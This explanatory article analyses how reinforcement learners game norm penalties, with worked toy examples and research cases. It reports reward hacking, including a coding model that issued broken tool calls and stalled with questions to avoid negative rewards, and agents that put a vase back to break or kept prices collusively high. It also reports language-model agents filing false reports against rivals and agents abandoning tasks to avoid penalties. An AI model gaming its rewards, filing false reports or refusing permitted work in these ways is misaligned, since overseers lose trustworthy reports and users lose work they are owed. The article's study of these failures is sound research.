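# How Reinforcement Learners Obey the Letter of a Norm Penalty and Defeat Its Purpose

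## Norm penalties in reinforcement learning and what it means to game one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and a designer decides which events produce it. If the designer also wants the program to respect a norm, such as a speed limit or a rule against walking on the grass, they often subtract a penalty from the reward each time a detector registers a violation.

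This arrangement often works, but the program may stop doing what triggers the penalty and do something else that defeats the norm's purpose. It may cause much the same harm in a way the penalty doesn't cover, create a situation in which the norm no longer applies, or abandon its task. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, reward hacking or norm avoidance, among other names, and they disagree about the remedy. Some blame careless drafting, while others hold that no list of violations can be complete. Some are content to patch each loophole as it turns up, and others want the program to learn what the norm is for.

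### Agents, rewards and policies

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each step the agent is in some state, which is the information available to it, such as its square on a grid, the pixels of a camera image, or a list of facts about its surroundings. It takes an available action, the world moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which may be negative. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, describes this in the standard way as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for every such step.

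A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward over time, so an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives twenty steps from now counts for about 3.6.

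In Q-learning, one common method, the agent estimates, for every pair of state and action, the total discounted reward it can expect from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterward. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Early on, it acts largely at random to gather experience. Once the estimates settle, it takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state. This calculation leaves out anything the designer wanted but did not turn into reward.

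### Norms, barriers and penalties

A norm is a rule that marks behaviour as required, forbidden or permitted. Unlike a physical barrier, it can be broken by the agent it applies to. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), a survey of systems made up of many software agents, uses "regimentation" for arrangements that make violations impossible and "regulation" for those that leave violations possible but give agents reason to abstain. A bank can regiment its own ledger so that no account is ever overdrawn, but it can only regulate the customer who writes a cheque for more than the account holds.

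*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives two reasons not to use barriers everywhere, even though they are much more reliable. Barriers are often impossible to build, and they are sometimes undesirable because a norm may need to have exceptions. For example, a driver in an emergency needs to be able to exceed the speed limit. When such an exception applies, acting against the norm no longer counts as a violation, and logicians call this the norm's defeat.

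Enforcement also needs a test for violations. Legal and moral rules lean on judgements about what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the manager. A designer of a reinforcement learner has to write some such test in code, as a condition that yields 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not. The condition is the letter of the norm. Its spirit is the purpose the norm was meant to serve. The agent's reward then takes this form:

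reward = task reward − λ × violation

Here λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective in a simulated community where a newcomer has to work out unfamiliar local rules while running an errand. When the newcomer breaks a rule, it still completes its move, but a red X then appears on it and λ is subtracted from its reward. The rules are arbitrary by design, so that no model can rely on customs it already knows. An agent can break these rules but can hardly game them, because gaming a norm means defeating its purpose and these rules have none. Most norms that designers care about do have a purpose, which is why they can be gamed.

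Designers like penalties partly because wrong moves are easier to describe than right ones. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) wanted a robotic vehicle to move among pedestrians as a polite person would. Nobody could write down precisely how people walk, but it was simple to penalise situations in which another agent approached on the wrong side, and the vehicle learned to keep right. A small, imprecise penalty was enough because two walkers who meet head on lose no time by passing on the right instead of the left. Agents usually have to give something up to follow a norm.

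The same asymmetry appears in more recent work on language-model agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that software can easily check whether an agent called a customer outside business hours, but not whether the call helped resolve a dispute. They kept the reward for success and added penalties for specific bad actions. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the agent did not achieve this by doing nothing. The small model they trained rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is better evidence about harm than about competence.

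Designers also use fixed penalties because they are convenient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that a fixed penalty gives a single quantity to optimise, fits into standard training software and needs little extra computation. They think this convenience causes problems later. A penalty turns a requirement into something that can be traded against reward, because it sets how much each violation lowers the objective but not how many violations are acceptable. A designer who lowers λ relaxes the requirement, though a colleague may see the change as routine tuning.

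### The lawn and the flower bed

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a house to a garden gate. Crossing the lawn is quickest and earns a reward of 10, crossing the flower bed earns 9, and staying at home earns 0. The pavement is longer and earns 6, and it runs so close to the grass that the robot accidentally touches the lawn one time in five. The norm is meant to protect the garden, but the designer penalises only contact with the lawn.

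The table gives the expected reward of each choice, with the highest in each column in bold. The last two columns are for the case where the designer has added the flower bed to the list.

| Choice | Lawn penalised, λ = 0.5 | Lawn penalised, λ = 8 | Lawn and bed penalised, λ = 8 | Lawn and bed penalised, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | **9.5** | 2 | 2 | −30 |
| Cross the flower bed | 9 | **9** | 1 | −31 |
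| Take the pavement | 5.9 | 4.4 | **4.4** | −2 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

At λ = 0.5 the robot crosses the lawn, because the lawn earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the flower bed earns 9. At λ = 8 the lawn earns only 2. The pavement earns 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.4, because the robot expects to incur a fifth of the penalty there. The flower bed still earns 9, so the robot tramples it. The robot switches from the lawn to the flower bed at λ = 1, and raising λ further never moves it to the pavement, which earns at most 6 while the flower bed earns 9 at every λ. A larger penalty only increases the flower bed's advantage over the other two routes.

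Once the designer penalises the bed as well, λ = 8 gives the intended result, with the pavement scoring 4.4, the lawn 2 and the bed 1. At λ = 40 the pavement's score falls to 6 − 0.2 × 40 = −2, and the robot stays at home.

With the patched penalty, the robot does what the designer intended only when λ is between 5 and 30. The pavement beats the lawn when 6 − 0.2λ exceeds 10 − λ, which requires λ above 5. It beats the bed once λ is above 3.75, so the lawn sets the lower limit. The pavement beats staying at home when 6 − 0.2λ exceeds 0, which requires λ below 30.

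The upper limit exists only because of accidents. A robot that never strayed from the pavement would earn 6 there at any λ, so the designer could set the penalty as high as they liked. If the chance of an accident is *p*, the range runs from 4/(1 − *p*) to 6/*p*, and it narrows as *p* grows. At *p* = 0.6 both ends equal 10. If *p* is above 0.6, no penalty makes the robot prefer the pavement, and raising the penalty moves it straight from the lawn to the sofa.

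Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-variable problem, which is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a fixed level. The penalised version minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. That curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the interval. When *c* is below 1, the solution is *x* = π/2, which violates the requirement. When *c* is above 1, the solution is *x* = 0, which meets the requirement but makes cos *x* as large as possible. No value of *c* gives the correct answer, which lies between these endpoints.

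*Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a penalty on Aurora, an agent that adjusts how fast a computer sends data, for raising the rate too many times in a row. A penalty of 4.5 worked. With a penalty below 2, the agent disregarded the rule, and with 10 or more, it no longer learned its main job properly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when rules accumulate. Their agent had to reach a goal in a game-like arena while keeping a marker in view, staying off lava and not running out of energy. Each rule had its own penalty weight, for which they tried seven values. With one rule, many of the weights gave good results. With two, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed the rules and still did the task well. With all three, none of 343 did. A finer search might have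 found a combination that worked, but each trial required training an agent from scratch.

The penalty's timing also shifts the range. Suppose the penalty reaches the robot only twenty steps after it walks on the grass, because a gardener has to notice the footprints. With γ at 0.95, a penalty of 8 then counts for about 2.9 when the robot chooses its route. The lawn is worth 7.1 and the pavement 5.4, so the robot takes the lawn again, even though the penalty covers every form of trespass.

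### Three forms of gaming

Trampling the flower bed is a near-equivalent act, meaning an unpenalised act that does much the same harm as the penalised one. The robot that stays at home is an example of task avoidance, in which an agent gives up or stalls its assigned task because attempting it risks a penalty.

A third form, the engineered exception, appears once the rule has an exception. Suppose the designer reasonably decides that the robot may cross the lawn without penalty whenever something blocks the pavement. The robot can now drag a dustbin across the pavement, losing 2 in time and effort, and then take the lawn. It earns 8 whatever the value of λ, compared with 4.4 on the pavement at λ = 8. This is the best choice available for every λ above 2, even with the flower bed on the list, so the pavement is no longer the best choice when λ is between 5 and 30.

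People also game norms. Alcaraz mentions the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which some observers attributed in part to the rule that dog owners could go out for walks. In a similar artificial example, an automated tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is running late, so it waits at a stop to take on more passengers, becomes late, and speeds. In a small simulation of this choice, the policy with the highest reward did this, although a tram that left on time could have reached its destination within the limit. In a version of the video game Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns points, but the player may eat ghosts only in self-defence when next to an orange one. The player therefore has good reason to move next to orange ghosts.

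These cases count as gaming because the agent helps bring about the exception. Someone who owned a dog before the lockdown and kept walking it was not gaming the rule, and a tram delayed by a fallen tree may properly make up time. Alcaraz's term "norm avoidance" covers engineered exceptions and other ways of formally obeying a norm while getting around its purpose.

### Violation, error and reward hacking

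Behaviour games a penalty when the reward favours it, the penalty does not apply to it, and it defeats the norm's purpose. Task avoidance meets the third condition least clearly, because a robot that stays at home does not damage the garden. But the designer attached the norm to an errand and wanted the errand done without damage to the garden, so on this reading a robot that never sets out also defeats the purpose. Someone who thinks the purpose is only to protect the plants would call the same behaviour a failed task, not a gamed norm.

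Crossing the lawn at λ = 0.5 is an open violation. The penalty applies exactly as the designer intended, but it is too small to outweigh the reward for crossing, so the garden is damaged. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known human parallel. Day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents rose. It did not fall again when the fine was removed. The paper connects this with incomplete contracts, agreements that leave some circumstances unaddressed. The parallel is only partial, because the robot's calculation has no equivalent of whatever changed in how the parents thought about lateness. In the penalised objective, a fine can never make a violation more attractive: crossing the lawn is worth 10 without the fine and 9.5 with it.

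Honest mistakes fail the test for gaming for a different reason. When the robot on the pavement brushes the grass by accident, it incurs the penalty, and it did not go there for a reward. A half-trained robot might also wander into the unpenalised flower bed at random, which would look like gaming. A designer can tell the two apart by changing the reward. At λ = 8, the designer can cut the value of crossing the bed from 9 to 3, below the pavement's 4.4, and retrain the robot. A robot that had been gaming the penalty will then move to the pavement. If it still wanders into the flowers, it has not learned the task.

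Among people, intention would settle such a question. Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021), in *Loopholes*, describe exploiting a loophole as doing what someone says but not what they want. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), an agent that does this must represent its own goal, infer the other party's, see that they conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. The delivery robot does none of this. It doesn't know that the garden matters to anyone and only picks the largest of four numbers. The test for gaming is therefore based on what the reward favours rather than on the agent's motives.

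Gaming a norm penalty is a form of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course and went round in circles hitting the same ones. The researchers blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked very well in both cases.

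"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" mean nearly the same thing, but usage varies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats them as synonyms and divides the cases into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, with a fuzzy border between the two. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that models learn in training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use. Most accounts distinguish a proxy reward, which is the reward as written, from a true reward, which would express what the designer wants. Many reward hacks involve no norm. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone earns reward for network coverage and hovers near users while its battery drains dangerously.

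Alcaraz would keep norm avoidance separate from reward hacking because a reward hacker fails at its task, whereas a norm avoider completes the task in a way the designer did not expect. The distinction seems to depend mostly on what the true reward includes. If the robot's true reward includes the state of the garden, then trampling the flower bed scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, as any other reward hack does. Gaming a penalty is then the kind of reward hacking in which the proxy and the true reward differ in how they treat a norm.

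*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid, a case small enough to check by hand. The robot can carry each of four pieces of dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy alone covered two pieces and delivered none. This was reward hacking, but the agent had no norm penalty to evade. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each use of the rug and for any dirt the robot still held when time ran out. An agent trained with these penalties used no rugs and delivered two pieces.

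The penalty only partly explains the final agent's performance. Half of each training batch was demonstrations of actual cleaning, and in an earlier version, where the software gradually overwrote those demonstrations, performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The final agent also ended its run holding one piece of dirt and incurred the penalty for it, which by the test above is a violation and not a gamed norm. It had no near-equivalent to switch to, because Osei had built a world with exactly two ways to satisfy the sensor without cleaning and had put both on the list.

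## Learners that switch to an unpenalised near-equivalent

In worlds larger than Osei's, a designer rarely knows how many unpenalised shortcuts remain. The cases below come from grid worlds, a simulated economy, a commercial coding assistant and simulated markets. In each, agents did well on their own rewards through behaviour that a penalty or law did not cover. None of them had to create an exception first, as the late tram in Alcaraz's example did.

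### Putting the vase back

A designer who wants a robot to leave its surroundings undamaged could list every fragile object, but the list would be long and probably incomplete. In the late 2010s several researchers tried to do without a list and penalised change itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this reward at every step:

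reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

Here β sets the size of the penalty, as λ did for the lawn. The baseline is a state of the world that counts as undisturbed, and the deviation is a number that grows as the present state departs from it. One measure of deviation, relative reachability, compares how quickly the agent could reach each possible state from the present state and from the baseline. The deviation is the average loss of reachability across states.

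The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works when only the agent changes its environment. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent's task is only to walk to a goal square. Eating the dish is an irreversible change, so it counts against the agent even though the customer does it. With two of the three deviation measures, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

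The next candidate is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten in that case too, so the agent is not penalised for the meal and leaves the dish alone. But this baseline failed a second test, in which the belt carries a vase that breaks when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline and the agent is penalised for it at every remaining step. The agent took the vase off, collected the 50, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

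Tuning the penalty doesn't help, as we can see with some invented numbers. Suppose the agent earns 50 for rescuing the vase, then loses *c* for each step the vase stays intact. If 15 steps remain after the rescue, and a vase put back on the belt breaks after three, the agent earns 50 − 15*c* by leaving the vase safe and 50 − 3*c* by putting it back. Putting it back earns more for any positive *c*. Once *c* exceeds about 16.7, even that is a net loss, so the agent never touches the vase and it breaks.

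The experimental results are consistent with this. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty. On a scale where 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 is offsetting, an agent with the standard form of relative reachability still scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Under two of the eight penalties they tested with this baseline, the agent did avoid offsetting. These two penalties measure only whether the agent can still reach a state, however slowly. Since a rescued vase can always go back on the belt, rescuing it incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

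Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found the same behaviour with a different measure, attainable utility preservation. For each of 30 randomly generated reward functions, they compared the most the agent could expect to earn after an action with the most it could expect after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total for doing nothing and multiplied by λ. With an inaction baseline, this agent also put the vase back. An ordinary Q-learner without a side-effect penalty did not, so the penalty had created the incentive. Dropping the penalty was not an attractive fix, however, because in other tests the ordinary learner pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner and bumped into a person, while the penalised agents did neither.

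Turner and colleagues changed the baseline instead. Their stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for taking the vase off the belt, at the moment it earns the reward. One step later, doing nothing means leaving the rescued vase where it is, so the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving it there but would incur a new one for putting it back. In the experiment, the agent left the vase off the belt. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline also passed the vase test.

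The repair created a new problem because it missed delayed effects. When an agent sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Both teams dealt with this by simulating what would follow if the agent either took the action or skipped it, and then did nothing further. Another problem remains wherever inaction is itself disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee on the seats then goes unpenalised because it is compared with a crash.

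The stepwise baseline also removes offsetting that a designer would want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up on this problem, gives the example of an agent that opens a door on its way to the store and should close it again. Closing the door undoes the agent's own effect, just as returning the vase does, but rescuing the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a means to it. The paper proposes using the task reward to distinguish the two cases. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) replies that harm can also come after the task is complete, and calls offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

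More recent work mostly builds on the same methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ while the agent operates, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Adjusting λ helps when the problem is the size of the penalty, but in the vase example no value of λ makes up for a bad baseline.

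### Moving income between tax years

A learner can also avoid a charge by changing when it acts. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. An agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with its labour. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year a planner, also a reinforcement learner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year the agents pay tax on what they earned, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares.

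High earners learned to shift work between years, alternating high and low incomes, and paid less tax than they would have on the same total spread evenly. Whether this works depends on how the tax rate changes with income. The table shows the tax on 200 coins earned over two years under two made-up schedules, each with one rate on the first 100 coins a year and another on anything above.

| Income in the two years | 40% on the first 100, then 10% | 10% on the first 100, then 40% |
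|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 200 and 0 | 50 | 50 |

Bunching saves 30 coins when the tax rate falls as income rises, and costs 30 when the rate rises with income. The simulations followed this pattern. An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports the alternation under the planner's own schedule and under the Saez schedule. The Saez schedule comes from a formula in tax theory and mostly set lower rates on higher incomes in that economy. Zheng and colleagues did not find the alternation under a schedule adapted from the 2018 US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

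The planner kept learning alongside the agents, so its final schedule already responded to their bunching, without anyone closing the loophole by hand. In the main four-agent setting, that schedule beat the Saez schedule by 8% on a welfare measure weighted towards low earners and by 12% on the product of equality and productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such rankings depend on the chosen measure of welfare and on the agents being limited to the simulated responses. They could not under-report their income, for example, because the simulator calculated it from the change in their coins.

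A tax is a charge, not a norm penalty. The planner doesn't forbid the agents to earn and would like them to earn more, so an agent that lowers its tax bill has not got around a prohibition. The case is relevant because a norm penalty can also be charged per day or per year. Suppose the flower bed is fenced off, there are no accidents, and the delivery robot pays a flat 8 for each day it touches the lawn, however often it does so. With one parcel a day, crossing the lawn earns 10 − 8 = 2 and using the pavement earns 6, so the robot uses the pavement. If it can hold back three parcels and deliver them on one day, crossing the lawn earns 30 − 8 = 22 and using the pavement earns 18, so it crosses the lawn three times. A penalty of 8 per crossing would remove the advantage, since the three crossings would earn only 30 − 24 = 6.

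### Broken tool calls and false reports

Some penalties fail because certain conduct never reaches the part of the system that applies them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on live use. It deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model came to escape negative rewards.

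One case involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing. Suppose a success counts for +1 and a failure for −1. A real attempt with a 30% chance of success then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded example counts for 0.

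Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the model could learn from examples that its trainers threw away, but the effect was probably indirect. Each failure on a hard task made a genuine attempt at such a task less likely. That probability shifted to other responses, and broken calls were among the few that training never discouraged. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. On the same invented scale, a broken call would then be worth −1, which is worse than trying.

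In the other case, part of Composer's reward came from the code changes it made, and asking the user a question produced no code that could count against it. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a bad choice. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function. This comes close to task avoidance, though asking a question, unlike staying at home, can look like diligent work.

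The negative rewards at Cursor penalised bad work in general, not violations of a particular norm. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies explicit norms among groups of language-model agents. In one of its three simulations, agents market products on social media and compete for users' votes. Rules adapted from a real platform's advertising policy forbid deceptive claims, among other things. Any agent can report another for a violation, and in the simplest version of the system a single report removes the accused agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the run.

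Half the agents in each group were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved marketing or reporting. These agents broke the rules more often than the others and also filed false reports against competitors. The system punished deceptive posts but not false reports, so an agent could benefit itself and harm others by filing one without being penalised. In the marketing simulation and in another where chatbots competed for users, compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as the rest.

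In the third simulation, where the agents fished from a shared lake, the same models reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign that the abuse was strategic, since a marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, whereas a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those who take too many fish. To reduce the abuse, they kept a reliability score for each agent and lowered it more steeply with each further false report. The best version of this system removed half as many good agents as the original while removing bad ones at the same rate. The agents saw their rewards from round to round but were not trained against the penalty by reinforcement learning, so the study shows that such a gap can be exploited, but not how readily a learner would find it by trial and error.

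### High prices without an agreement

Competition law may offer a much larger example. Many jurisdictions forbid rivals to agree on prices but do not forbid high prices as such. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes poster sellers on Amazon who agreed on prices and wrote software to carry out the agreement, a case that US law handles easily. Software that arrived at high prices without an agreement would do customers much the same harm but would generally be lawful.

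*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learners can keep prices high without communicating. In its main experiment, two Q-learning programs with no prior knowledge of the market sold competing products. In each period, both chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the period before. After several hundred thousand periods or more, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their extra profit was 70% to 90% of what a perfect cartel would have gained.

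Each program's reward in training was its own profit, with no penalty to evade, so it did not switch to high prices from a forbidden alternative. The link to gaming a penalty is therefore hypothetical. If a firm penalised its pricing program for every message to a competitor, the penalty would never apply to programs like these, which send no messages, and prices would not change. This would count as gaming the penalty, but it would not show that penalties push learners towards such behaviour.

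Researchers still disagree about why the prices stay high. Calvano and colleagues found that when one program cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war before both gradually returned to the old level. They concluded that each had learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the pattern of response, but found that the pattern does not establish deterrence. When they stopped the learning and paired programs from separate runs, coordination fell by 80%. The programs had adapted closely to particular partners rather than learning a general strategy for sustaining a cartel. Customers pay the higher price under either explanation, but the difference matters for any rule that defines tacit collusion by its mechanism.

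Two other doubts about the 2020 result have weakened. The first was that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and few firms could wait that long. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more modern learning algorithm reached collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs. The second was whether anything similar happens outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Programs responding to each other would produce this pattern, although margins alone cannot show what the software had learned.

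Some proposed laws would leave this gap open. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes US proposals to ban pricing algorithms altogether or to ban channels of communication between them. A ban on communication channels would not affect algorithms that never communicate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) instead discusses requiring every seller's algorithm to pass an audit of how far its pricing is from non-collusive behaviour.

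A penalty can also be tied to the overcharge itself. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested this on pairs of language-model agents, using an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Under instructions that stressed profitability, the agents averaged 0.569, and all seven runs ended above the competitive price. A warning that the authorities were monitoring the market lowered the index to 0.242, but six runs still ended above the competitive price. Garra then subtracted from each agent's profit the chance of detection multiplied by the agent's accumulated overcharge. The index fell to 0.080, and three runs ended above the competitive price. The agents did not know the rule and saw only their reduced profits.

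This penalty leaves little room for a near-equivalent because it applies to high prices however the agents reach them. But it requires knowing the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula and a real authority would have to estimate from firms' costs and customers' behaviour. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one model with seven runs per condition, and the agents followed written instructions rather than being trained on the penalty.

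### Shared features and frequency

In all these cases the penalty, tax or legal rule depends on something that can change while the harm stays much the same. The vase penalty depended on a comparison with an imagined world, and the tax depended on income within a single year. Cursor's negative rewards depended on whether an example stayed in the data, and the sanction in the marketing simulation depended on someone filing a report. Competition law depends on there being an agreement. The successful repairs changed what the penalty or tax applied to. Where its size was a factor, as with the vase, no size would have worked.

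It is much harder to say how often this happens. Krakovna and colleagues collected cases of specification gaming from existing lists and other researchers' contributions, but the collection doesn't count the cases where no gaming occurred. People send in surprising failures, and few would write up a penalty that worked, so gaming looks more common than it is. But the collection also leaves out every case that nobody noticed. Composer's surplus of questions might have passed for caution if Cursor had not been tracking how often it edited code. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

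Experiments give rates of failure, but these often do not show how common the failure is in general use. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight penalties in the vase test produced offsetting, two avoided it and one gave mixed results. The test was designed to provoke offsetting, so these results do not show how often penalties produce it elsewhere. To estimate that frequency, researchers would need to choose a sample of penalised learners before anyone knew how they behaved, and check for harm without relying on the penalty's own detector.

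## Learners that avoid the task to avoid the penalty

An agent that finds no unpenalised substitute for a forbidden act can avoid the penalty by not attempting its task. This can happen even when the list of violations is complete. Sometimes the agent gives up because every way of doing the task is too risky. At other times a compliant way exists, but the agent settles on doing nothing before finding it.

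### The break-even condition

Let *V* be what finishing the task is worth to the agent, compared with doing nothing and after subtracting the cost of time and effort. Let *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chances that it commits a violation at each step if it tries. With a penalty of λ and a discount factor of γ, the agent gives up when

λ × (*p*₀ + γ*p*₁ + γ²*p*₂ + …) > *V*

The left side is the expected penalty for attempting the task, summed over every step where the learner risks a penalty. The delivery robot stayed at home once λ passed 30 because, at λ = 30, the expected penalty of 0.2 × 30 equals the reward of 6 it could earn on the pavement.

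Because the risk of a penalty adds up with each step, an agent abandons long tasks more readily than short ones. Suppose *V* is 6, λ is 8 and the agent slips once in a hundred steps. If we ignore discounting, a 50-step task has an expected penalty of 4, so the agent attempts it. With the same rule and the same skill, the agent doesn't attempt a 100-step task, because the expected penalty is 8.

Discounting can also make an agent stall. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a walking robot that earned its task reward only at the end of an episode, but incurred penalties throughout for collisions, abrupt movements and strain on its joints. Because discounting made later penalties count for less, the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run for the target. Its designers countered this by adding a small penalty for waiting far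 from the target.

### Giving up too early in training

The chances of a violation in the break-even condition depend on how the agent behaves now, not on how well it could behave with practice. A beginner breaks rules often, so attempting the task brings heavy penalties, while doing nothing loses it little. If it settles on doing nothing, it stops getting the practice it needs to improve. A Q-learner mostly waits once waiting has the highest estimated value and random exploration has tapered off. It may then never follow the compliant route to the end, which would leave its low estimate for that route uncorrected.

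Several robotics teams have trained learners that avoided the task to avoid the penalty. In *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of entries to a contest on simulated walking, one team's agents stood still because the original reward deducted very little for not moving. The team multiplied that deduction by 8, up to a cap, so that standing still scored slightly below zero while walking at the right speed scored 10. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that learned to stand still because this satisfied several penalties at once. Its designers multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at zero and rose slowly to one. The robot first learned to walk in any manner, and the growing penalties then refined its gait.

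Phasing in a penalty can create bad habits. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a reward that changed during training worked best in every scenario except one involving a car. There, the early reward taught agents to dash in front of the car, and they had trouble unlearning this later. Stopping early is not always a mistake, however. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) trained agents to decide when to stop experimenting, with a cost for each experiment. Ordinary training favoured stopping earlier, while a version with long initial training runs favoured stopping later. At the larger of the costs tested, stopping earlier and stopping later earned about the same reward.

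Li and Shi trained command-line agents that took fewer harmful actions without becoming passive, but they also found conditions under which agents do become passive. They trained a language model to prove theorems with a penalty for invalid proof steps and no reward for finishing. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because an agent can avoid errors by attempting nothing. They call this the inaction trap. When they added credit for valid progress, one run recovered fully, but the other two still collapsed.

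The same problem appeared in an airline customer-service benchmark. Under general rules, such as confirming before making a call to the booking system, the agent stopped making the risky calls altogether within a handful of training rounds. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, fixed this problem, but on average the service was no better than with rewards for the outcome alone.

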